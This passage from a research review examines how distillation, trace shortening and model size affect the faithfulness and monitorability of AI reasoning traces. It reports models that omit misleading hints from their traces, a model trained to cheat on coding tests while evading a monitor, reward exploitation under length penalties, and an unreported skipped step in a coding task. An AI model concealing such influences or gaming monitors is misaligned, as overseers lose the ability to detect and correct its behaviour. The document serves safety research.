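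The weaker teacher was Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning switched off. Its student's accuracy improved less (78.8% by majority vote), and its errors, as judged by Kimi-K2.6, increased about half as much. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the damage is not a general effect of this kind of training. But under the other two judges, the two teachers' students were almost level, at 15.6% and 17.3% with GLM-4-32B and 26.4% and 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. The weaker teacher also came from the same model family as the student, which may have made its traces easier to imitate.

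Tests with other students show that the effect is not limited to one 8-billion-weight model. It was smaller in the two larger Qwen3 models, though no smaller at 32 billion weights than at 14 billion. It also appeared on other medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, the original distilled student was no more accurate than before distillation (59.4%, compared with 59.6%), yet its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

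### Where the extra correct answers come from

Jiang and colleagues explain why a student can choose better answers even though its steps are less reliable. They look at how often the student had already picked the right answer before distillation. The table groups the questions by where the right answer ranked among the original student's 64 attempts.

| Rank of the right answer before distillation | Questions | Change in its share of attempts | Became right | Became wrong |
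|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 951 | −2.2 points | 0 | 40 |
| 2nd | 196 | +28.0 points | 123 | 0 |
| 3rd | 56 | +20.2 points | 21 | 0 |
| 4th | 22 | +27.5 points | 8 | 0 |
| Never chosen | 48 | +18.5 points | 7 | 0 |

For 123 of the 159 questions that became right, the right answer was already the second most common before distillation. For example, if 36 of the 64 attempts choose A, 24 choose the correct C and 4 choose something else, a gain of 28 percentage points moves about 18 attempts to C, which then wins with 42. The student could already produce the right answer, and distillation made it more likely to do so. Across all questions, the share of correct attempts rose by only 4.7 points, but the accuracy of the majority answer rose by about twice as much because many of the changes were on close votes.

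A student can get better at choosing among four options while still making false claims in its explanations, because it can learn which option its teacher would favour without having the knowledge to explain the choice correctly. The step error rate also rose by 6.0 points on questions the student had already been getting right and by 10.9 points on those where the right answer had ranked second, so the errors don't come from the newly solved questions. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, these increases average about 8 points, half the main result's average increase per question, so the figures may come from one of the more lenient judges.

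Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, give a more extreme example of how little the answer can depend on a true trace. They trained small models on traces that named the wrong type of question and the wrong supporting fact, followed by the right answer. On questions about who worked where at a given time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on false traces, 52.9% after true ones and 60.3% after training on answers alone. On a set of web search questions, true traces led to a higher score than false ones (26.3% compared with 20.3%). False traces therefore don't generally improve accuracy, but a student model's accuracy can hold up even when it trains on many of them.

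### Where the effect weakens or disappears

Outside medicine, the results were mixed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, distillation on mathematics solutions barely changed the student's accuracy (92.4% to 92.6%) but raised its step error rate from 6.7% to 11.3%. Jiang and colleagues don't count this as a replication because the teacher's step error rate, 8.8%, was higher than the original student's. But the distilled student's rate was higher than the teacher's too, so mathematics looks more like a milder case of the medical result than an exception to it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and the step error rate barely changed (9.2% to 8.6%).

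The effect appeared to reverse in Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy on MedQA. Distillation raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6% and lowered its step error rate from 56.5% to 49.1%. But the judge could not label 14.9% of the distilled model's steps, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were false, the error rate would be about 57%, roughly the same as before distillation.

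Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest under two conditions. First, the answer reveals little about whether the explanation is correct, as when a single-letter answer follows a chain of claims about symptoms, mechanisms and excluded diseases. Second, the student can write like an expert but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right. Science questions with short explanations don't meet the first condition, and Mistral-7B doesn't meet the second because it was still learning the task. This account is plausible, but it rests on a few models and datasets that differ in many other ways.

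*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found the opposite result in medicine. It trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on about 40,000 medical questions with generated traces and had GPT-4o check each step against medical textbooks. The average share of steps that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. This student had not yet learned to follow instructions, so, like Mistral-7B, it may have had more to gain. But its steps became less informative. The average score for how much each step helped a separate model predict the correct answer fell from 0.39 to 0.22.

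Nobody has identified what caused the damage in Jiang and colleagues' student. One possibility is that learning new facts damaged the model's existing knowledge, an effect reported in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). After learning that an invented city was in Greece, a model in that study made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A student that picks up unfamiliar medical facts from its teacher could lose related facts it already knew in the same way.

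Another possibility is that students learn how to reason more easily than they learn facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with random lookup tables, whose entries a model can only memorize. On-policy distillation taught students to combine known entries in new ways, and they reached 79% accuracy on unfamiliar structures, but they answered only 13% of questions about new tables correctly. One student's trace was perfectly formatted but contained wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. These students are only partly comparable to the medical student, because Jiang and colleagues trained on the teacher's own text. When Tang and Yang used a method closer to Jiang's, accuracy on new tables was 54% for one student and 93% for another. Still, a medical test can require facts that were not in any training trace.

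### A false step can be faithful

In one case from *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, a patient had lost hearing after chemotherapy, and answering the question required knowing how the responsible drug works. The model identified carboplatin as the cause, wrongly stated that it acts by generating free radicals, and gave the wrong answer. If that claim led to the answer, the step is false but faithful, and a reader can see where the reasoning failed. A trace is unfaithful if a hint it never mentions decided the answer, even if every statement in it is true.

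A trace can therefore contain more false steps without being less faithful. Jiang and colleagues' student may even have come to rely more on its trace after distillation. In an early-answering test, the original student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75 before writing any steps, compared with 0.64 for the distilled student. The distilled student also settled on its answer later, after 1.69 steps instead of 1.35. This is evidence against the distilled student picking an answer first and then inventing support for it. As with other distilled models, though, a forced early answer may understate what the student has already computed, and the test doesn't show whether the false steps affected the answer.

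Studies of longer traces suggest that many false steps don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps of 1,260 traces build on one another. In the three reasoning models it covered, including DeepSeek-R1, most false steps did not feed into the final answer, often because the model corrected them within a few steps. But the links visible in the text did not match measurements of which steps causally influenced which, so a step that looks unused may still have had an effect. None of the models was a distilled student, and the short medical traces leave less room for corrections.

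### Would a reader notice?

Someone who checks a trace for plausibility may well miss these errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows two Qwen models answering the same medical question with equally fluent and confident explanations of the same length. The explanations differ on one point of anatomy, which decides the answer, and a reader who doesn't know the anatomy can't tell which is right.

People can be good at finding errors under easier conditions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people short traces, some with a single planted error. In plain step-by-step traces, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged only 7.7% of correct traces. But they knew to look for an error, and each planted error was either a miscalculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step,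 whereas a false medical claim usually contradicts neither.

Readers detected errors less often in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), where 800 people each read one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. They reported an error in 66% of explanations with invented details, 39% of those with a missing step and 16% of those with no planted error. Confident wording made them less likely to report one (41%, compared with 50% for cautious wording). Those who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Because participants could check invented details against the picture, it is reasonable to infer that patients would catch fewer false medical claims, but nobody has tested this with traces from a distilled model.

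Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, though it may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists saw only a suggested category, with no reasoning. The review calls it plausible that fluent text would make people defer even more, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

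Hedging words such as "might" or "possibly" would not warn a reader about the change either. In Jiang and colleagues' student, steps with these words were about 23 points more likely to be false than other steps, nearly the same difference as before distillation. But the student hedged hardly more than before (0.40 to 0.42 on their measure), even though far more of its steps were false. A reader who had learned how much to trust the student's unhedged steps before distillation would now trust them too much.

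The consequences for automated monitors also have to be inferred. A monitor that checks only whether a trace reads like sound reasoning could easily approve the distilled student's traces, since students copy a teacher's style more reliably than its reasoning. Model judges have already missed a decline in quantized models' explanations that people noticed. Kimi-K2.6's results suggest that checking each claim separately works better, but this requires a judge with the relevant knowledge and many more calls to it.

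False steps could also hide misconduct from a monitor that checks facts. A false claim can be a sign that a model is inventing a justification, such as for an answer it took from a hint. But one invented claim would hardly stand out in a trace that already contains three ordinary mistakes, and a monitor that flagged every trace with a false step would flag most traces. The model's internal activity might help detect false steps. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on it to predict which steps the judge would call false, and it scored about 0.82 both before and after distillation (guessing would give 0.5). Part of that score came from a step's position in the trace, since later steps were more often false.

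## Does training a model to think briefly hide what influenced it?

Developers can also make a reasoning model cheaper to run by training it to write shorter traces, without changing its size. Heavy shortening can hide what influenced an answer, but moderate shortening often does not. In some experiments, shortened traces mentioned misleading hints less often, though the hints still changed the answers. In another, shortened traces attributed answers to hints more often. These experiments compare the same model before and after the training, so they give direct evidence about trace shortening. They give only indirect evidence about quantized and pruned models, because none of them tested a model that was also quantized or pruned.

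### What a length penalty rewards

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, added a length penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 − α σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the correct responses to the same problem, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71.

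After 100 training steps, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote about half as many tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy, and 16% fewer on the 2024 AIME with slightly better accuracy. Arora and Zanette point out that developers can combine this training with pruning and quantization. Developers may well want to, because pruning or quantizing a model aggressively makes its traces longer.

The penalty favours removing words that don't help the model reach a correct answer. Suppose a model chooses B because the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is B. Writing "The professor says B, and I trust that" makes the trace longer but doesn't make B any more likely to be right, so the model gets a slightly higher reward without the sentence.

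Training a model to think briefly can also remove words of doubt. *ExpThink* (2026) used reinforcement learning to shorten traces on mathematics problems. Uses of "But" fell by 79% and "Wait" by 86%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The number of reasoning steps fell by only 63%, so these words also became rarer per step. Most of the lost doubts were probably useless, but some admissions of outside influence could disappear with them, as with the penalty on hesitation words in quantized models.

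However, training usually uses mathematics problems without hints, so the penalty rarely acts on an admission directly. The model would have to learn a broader habit, such as leaving out whatever the calculation doesn't need, and then apply it when a hint appears.

### Hints that disappear from the trace

Little (2026) tested whether models trained to write shorter traces leave out what influenced them, in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*. According to NeuronFeed's *Length Penalties in AI Reasoning Models Reduce Transparency Without Stopping Bias*, Little trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to write traces of different lengths, then gave them questions with misleading hints. The models mentioned the hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often in shortened traces than in longer ones, but the hints influenced their answers at nearly the same rate.

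NeuronFeed reports that a monitor detected 49% of misleading influences in the 14B model with the shortest traces, down from 69%, and 48% in the 4B model, down from 60%. Both models kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

A shorter trace has less room to mention anything, so the experiment also compared the trained model's traces with full traces cut to the same length by deleting random sentences. The trained model's traces still mentioned the hints far less often. For example, suppose a full trace mentions the hint in three sentences and random deletion keeps 30% of all sentences. At least one mention will survive 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the time. If only 40% of the trained model's traces mention the hint, training has removed more mentions than random deletion would.

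This control shows that length alone doesn't explain the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the training specifically suppressed admissions that a hint had an influence. A model that had only learned to skip restating the prompt would also mention hints less often.

### Mentioning a hint is not the same as crediting it

The LessWrong post *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a co-author, reports the opposite effect. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with Arora and Zanette's reward, then ran a hint test on 5,000 MMLU questions. Their judge counted a trace as acknowledging the hint only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, acknowledgement rates rose as the length penalty got stronger, roughly in proportion to the tokens saved.

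The post says Arora and Zanette found a decline, but they measured it by searching traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Feron and the co-author tried both methods on Arora and Zanette's shortened models. Checking for mentions largely reproduced the earlier figures, but acknowledgement increased under the stricter judge.

Training a model to think briefly can make its traces mention a hint less often but credit it more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 answers switch to the hinted option. Before shortening, 80 traces mention the hint, but 50 of those claim to have reached the answer independently, so only 30 credit it. After shortening, 60 mention it and 40 credit it, because the training mostly removed false claims of independence. Young's comparison of classifiers showed that the distinction between mentioning a hint and crediting it can reverse the ranking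 of models.

Some of the decline in Little's experiment could therefore come from losing mentions that never credited the hint. The monitor's lower detection rate is harder to explain this way, unless the monitor tended to flag traces just for naming the hint.

Feron and the co-author could not explain their result. Traces of some lengths were more candid than others even before training, but the change in length could account for only about 41% of the increase in candour under the strongest penalty. When asked afterwards, the model trained to think briefly was also more likely to admit that it had used the hint. This held even when it was reading a trace written by the original model, which suggests that the training had changed more than its writing style.

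The same post describes a shortcut that the traces did not reveal. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. After its reasoning was heavily shortened, the model often made the change correctly but stopped before copying later parts of the code that should have stayed unchanged. A judge reading the traces could not detect the omission, because the model never wrote that it would stop early. Shortened traces could therefore reveal more about hints and still not show that work is missing.

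### How far can developers shorten a trace?

The amount of shortening seems to matter a great deal. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three training methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed limit during training, so it puts no pressure on responses that are already short. A group penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. The third method, L1, states a target length in the prompt and penalizes any departure from it:

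reward = 1[correct] − α |target − length|

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the training problems came from mathematics competitions.

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models questions that contained information about the user's views, such as political leanings, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace that this information had changed the answer. They scored the monitor with g-mean², the measure that Guan and colleagues introduced. Some traces were 70% shorter than before, but the monitor's score for a model trained to think briefly was never more than 0.08 below its score for the original model. Even the shortest traces usually began by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

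The results on medical questions were less reassuring. The prompt claimed that most colleagues, or most doctors, would choose a particular wrong answer. Most shortened models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered the scores of all three models by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In one case, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong drug for a feverish patient with rigid muscles, before and after shortening. In the original trace, the model gave the claim about other doctors as its reason, but in the shortened trace it made a clinical argument for the same drug.

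Some of the failing traces did mention the cue. With the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue but treated it as confirmation of its own reasoning in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. One trace said, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A search for mentions of the cue would have counted that trace as an acknowledgement.

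The drop in monitorability correlated with how much the traces were shortened relative to the original model's (0.68), not with their absolute length. A rule such as "keep at least 500 tokens" would therefore be a poor safeguard. This pattern may reconcile some of the conflicting results, since Little's detection figures come from the shortest traces. But it can't explain why Feron and their co-author saw acknowledgement rise even when they cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length.

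Earlier studies also disagreed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing word count, although some models avoided the penalty by reasoning in Chinese while exploiting flaws in their reward. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on simple artificial tasks. Guan and colleagues similarly found that longer thinking tends to make models easier to monitor.

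### Less predictable answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps another model predict answers to similar questions. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

gain = (a with trace − a without trace) ÷ (1 − a without trace)

For the original Qwen3-8B, traces raised prediction accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 30% of the possible improvement. This percentage, used as the score, fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. On Qwen3-8B, however, the group penalty shortened traces by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

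Most of the losses occurred because the models answered less consistently. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good its trace is. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and this was clear from its traces. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, raised glucose was still the main risk in its traces, but the model predicted diabetes for only about half of the patients with moderately raised glucose and for a quarter of those with normal levels. Its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

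These losses do not mean that the traces leave out what influenced the model, because a trace can accurately describe one attempt and still predict the next one poorly. The losses matter more to someone who reads a few traces to learn how a model makes decisions than to a monitor that reads every trace as it is produced.

### Changes in the answers themselves

A model with shortened reasoning may also behave worse, which makes monitoring more important. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with their originals on harmful requests, questions that the supplied text could not answer, and general questions in 29 languages. It tested the models' answers but not whether their traces reported what influenced those answers, so its evidence on faithfulness is indirect.

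The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. "L1" is the version trained to hit an exact length. The last column comes from a variant that Zeng and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely.

| Measure | Original | L1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled harmful and harmless requests correctly | 68.8% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
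| Completed harmful multi-step tasks (lower is better) | 55.5% | 61.7% | 55.4% |
| Recognized unanswerable questions | 75.8% | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Multilingual accuracy | 65.9% | 68.2% | 65.6% |

L1 made the model less safe but slightly improved its results on the other two measures. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, L1 barely changed safety but cut the recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that was safe on one model will be safe on another.

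Zeng and colleagues trained the DPO variant on pairs in which the preferred response was both shorter and better. This cut trace length by 19.3% on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The variant's score on 400 harmful and harmless requests fell by 3.8 points, which could be due to chance with so few prompts. But its output on that test was only 5% shorter than the original's, compared with 19% for L1, so it may have kept more of its safety partly because it shortened less. In a stronger example, DPO cut the average output of a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from 1,378 tokens to 376 on the same test, while the score rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

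### Restoring what shortening removed

Further training can repair some of the damage to the traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first shortened the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty. A judge model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, the two properties that Emmons and colleagues defined. The combined score is the geometric mean:

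monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

Under the geometric mean, a trace that is perfectly readable (4) but leaves out much of the reasoning (1) scores 2, while an ordinary average would give it 2.5. This keeps good writing from fully making up for missing steps.

To restore the score, Anwar and colleagues did not reward the judge's ratings. They rewarded traces for being informative about the output that followed. For each problem x, the model writes n traces z, each followed by an output o, and trace i earns

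rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average across all the traces, the difference in brackets is log 2, or about 0.69. A vague trace earns almost nothing, because its output would be just as likely after any of the others. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing what it outputs after a given trace, which makes it costly to invent a private code.

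The table shows the average score and median trace length in tokens, using the model with the most heavily shortened traces and the looser of two limits on how far its outputs could change.

| Benchmark | Original | Shortened | After further training | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79, 881 | 3.48, 261 | 3.66, 384 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96, 258 | 3.87, 89 | 3.91, 119 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
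| AIME | 3.87, 2,646 | 3.63, 1,255 | 3.69, 1,637 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The model trained on GPQA questions, which may partly explain why it recovered most on GPQA Diamond. The losses were also small to begin with, about 0.3 points or less on a four-point scale. Accuracy suffered more, with AIME accuracy falling from 77.9% to 58.8% after shortening and recovering only to 64.2% with the further training, though Anwar and colleagues call the effect of shortening on performance slight.

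### More faithful, or only more readable?

The judge rates whether a trace is clear and contains enough reasoning to reach the output. A complete, well-written rationalization could receive the highest score, so a higher score does not establish that the traces became more faithful.

The training reward is harder to satisfy with good writing alone, because the trace has to make its own output more likely. Anwar and colleagues tested whether this made the model's answers depend more on its traces. They had the model continue from successively longer parts of each trace and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, the share of traces with at least one such passage fell from 41.9% in the original model to 37.4% after shortening, then returned to 41.9% after the further training. The recovery is encouraging, but with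 198 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

A real increase in causal reliance would still not ensure that a trace mentions a hint that influenced the answer. In the earlier example about where to find magazines, the trace never mentions the professor's opinion but predicts the answer very well, so it could earn a high reward. The reward also measures only the information about the answer that a trace adds to the prompt, which already contains the hint. If the model follows the hint every time, saying so in the trace adds no such information.

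The best evidence that the method does more than improve readability comes from a model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tests without alerting a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheating before the further training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, so the training mostly reduced cheating rather than making it visible. The method also helped with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that nobody had trained to conceal anything. One monitor's accuracy at predicting that model's unsafe responses to harmful requests rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

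Neither of these models had shortened traces. A hint test on the GPT-OSS-120B model with shortened traces, before and after the further training, would show whether the method also restores admissions that a length penalty removed.

### Shortening the teacher's traces

A developer can also shorten the traces before distillation, so that the student learns to be brief from the start. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers. Two other models rewrote these traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length, on average. Students with 0.8 to 20 billion weights then trained on either the original or the rewritten traces.

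Students trained on rewritten traces produced reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter, but students trained on the original traces were more accurate in every comparison. Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.6% after full training on one teacher's original traces, and 83.4% and 81.7% on the two rewritten sets. Cutting the original traces off at the same length usually worked no better than rewriting them, and often worked worse for smaller students. The rewritten traces therefore kept useful reasoning that cutting would have lost.

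Griot and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, so their results are only indirect evidence about faithfulness. But a rewritten trace might lose an admission that a hint mattered, because they asked the rewriting model to keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the final answer, and such an admission is none of these. The rewriting model also saw the answer, as the teacher did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where students learned to state conclusions early and argue towards them. That problem should be smaller here because the rewriter had a real trace to summarize, but the student still learns from a tidied account that leaves out most of what the teacher wrote before reaching its answer.

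## Are smaller models easier or harder to monitor than larger ones?

A model's size is a poor guide to how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model of similar ability. But in a hint test of 12 public models, the larger ones tended to acknowledge hints more often, though the models also differed in training. This evidence is indirect for compressed models, because developers trained most of the tested models at their present size and nobody tested the compressed ones alongside their parents.

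### A smaller model that thinks for longer

The OpenAI results come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, which the company summarizes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The study used 24 test environments of three kinds: tests that add hints or make similar changes to the prompt, problems with few known solution methods, and tasks whose outcome shows what the model did.

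In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. Models also tended to be easier to monitor when they thought for longer.

Larger models could be harder or easier to monitor than smaller ones. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may work out more without writing it down. A smaller model may be worse at using its trace. To compare sizes, OpenAI trained a series of models whose amount of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

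The researchers ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort. They then compared models of equal ability on g-mean², the product of the monitor's true positive and true negative rates. They measured ability as the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems. In general, a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort and get similar ability with better monitorability.

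The price is more computation. The work of writing a trace is roughly

cost ≈ weights used per token × tokens written

As an invented example, a model that uses 40 billion weights and writes 1,000 tokens needs 40 trillion units of computation on this scale. A model a quarter of the size that writes 8,000 tokens needs 80 trillion, twice as much. With the same 80 trillion, the large model could write 2,000 tokens, which would make it slightly more capable but less monitorable than the small one. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the lost ability that come with choosing the smaller model.

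The table compares two models that OpenAI released publicly, GPT-OSS-120B (117 billion weights) and GPT-OSS-20B (21 billion), to show how far extra thinking can make up for size. The figures come from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which measured ability at different effort levels but not monitorability.

| Benchmark | 120B, low effort | 20B, medium effort | 20B, high effort |
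|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1595 | 1998 | 2230 |
| MMLU | 85.9% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 53.0% | 41.8% | 42.5% |

At high reasoning effort, the smaller model overtakes the larger one on the three benchmarks that OpenAI used to measure ability in its monitorability study. In health conversations it stays more than 10 points behind, probably because it knows less, and thinking for longer hardly helps. The monitorability tax could therefore be much higher for tasks that depend on knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured ability only in subjects close to those it trained on. It also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a clear outlier.

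Follow-up questions may be a way to get more reasoning to monitor with less compute. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor the new trace as well. This generally made monitoring more accurate, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up and not the trace behind it. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An operator could save such questions for responses that need a closer look.

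### A compressed model is not simply a small one

The small models in OpenAI's series were small from the start. A quantized model has as many layers and weights as its parent, so it can carry out as many consecutive steps in a forward pass, only less precisely. OpenAI's reason for expecting small models to write down more of their reasoning does not clearly apply to quantized models. It applies better to a pruned model that has lost whole layers. A distilled student is the most similar to OpenAI's small models because it usually starts out small, but it learns to reason from a larger model's text.

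OpenAI lengthened traces by raising the reasoning effort, but heavily quantized or pruned models often write longer traces because they repeat themselves or reopen settled questions. This extra text may be useless to a monitor.

OpenAI included one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, when it compared its models with other developers' models. The comparison did not include that model's teacher or the student model before distillation, so it cannot show what distillation changed.

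### Twelve public models

Young's hint test covers a much wider range of models, with 41,832 responses in all. The table gives each model's size, its accuracy without hints and its acknowledgement rate as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Some are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights (the active weights) for each token, so the table lists both total and active weights.

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Active weights (billions) | Accuracy | Acknowledgement rate |
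|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 37 | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 32 | 73.3% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 11 | 87.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 86.9% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 86.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 3 | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 9 | 72.4% | 60.9% |
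| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 7 | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 79.0% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 71.8% | 39.7% |

Young fitted a line to the acknowledgement rates against the logarithm of the active weights and found almost no relation, with the line explaining only 7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.07). This result is very uncertain because only 11 of the models have a known size. The published figures imply that the rate rises by about 2 points with each doubling of the active weights, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

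Total weights are a much better predictor, with an R² of about 0.55 in the same calculation, or 0.49 with the rates from Young's other classifier, the phrase search and panel. More accurate models also tended to acknowledge hints more often (a correlation of 0.69). Young concludes that training and model family matter more than size, but these figures are consistent with size or ability mattering too. They can't establish that either one causes the difference, because the largest models also come from different developers and were trained differently.

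The two OLMo models come from the same developer and are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of sizes, although one is version 3 and the other version 3.1. Which of the two acknowledged hints more often depends on the classifier used to judge the traces. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 81.0% for the larger model and 56.9% for the smaller one. With the other classifier, it was 71.9% for the larger model and 80.2% for the smaller one.

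The share of influential hints acknowledged in the traces varied almost as much by type of hint as by model. Across all 12 models, it was 79.4% for hints that came from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% for those that cited a professor and 35.5% for those that cited the model's own earlier answer.

Models with longer traces did not consistently have higher acknowledgement rates. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest traces, with a median of 951 tokens, and the second-highest acknowledgement rate. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth in acknowledgement rate. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, which mainly concerns the same model thinking for longer. A model that usually writes long traces may use the extra tokens to check its arithmetic.

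Young also searched the traces and final answers for words related to the hints. The words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A word search is a crude test, but the gap supports OpenAI's finding that monitors do much better when they can read the trace.

### Two compressed models among the twelve

According to their makers, two of Young's models involve compression. One, Nemotron-Nano-9B, is a pruned and distilled model with an acknowledgement rate of 60.9%. Young describes it as a hybrid of the Transformer and Mamba designs, which matches version 2. For that version, NVIDIA (2025) reports that it started with a 12-billion-weight model it had already trained to reason, removed 6 of the 62 layers, and narrowed the rest. It then trained the smaller model on about 136 billion tokens to match the original's next-token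 probabilities, a more detailed form of distillation than copying text. Further training included reinforcement learning.

A developer could easily miss this history because the overview on NVIDIA's model card describes the model as "trained from scratch". The card also lists DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models as sources of reasoning traces for the training data, so the model learned from other companies' models as well as from its parent.

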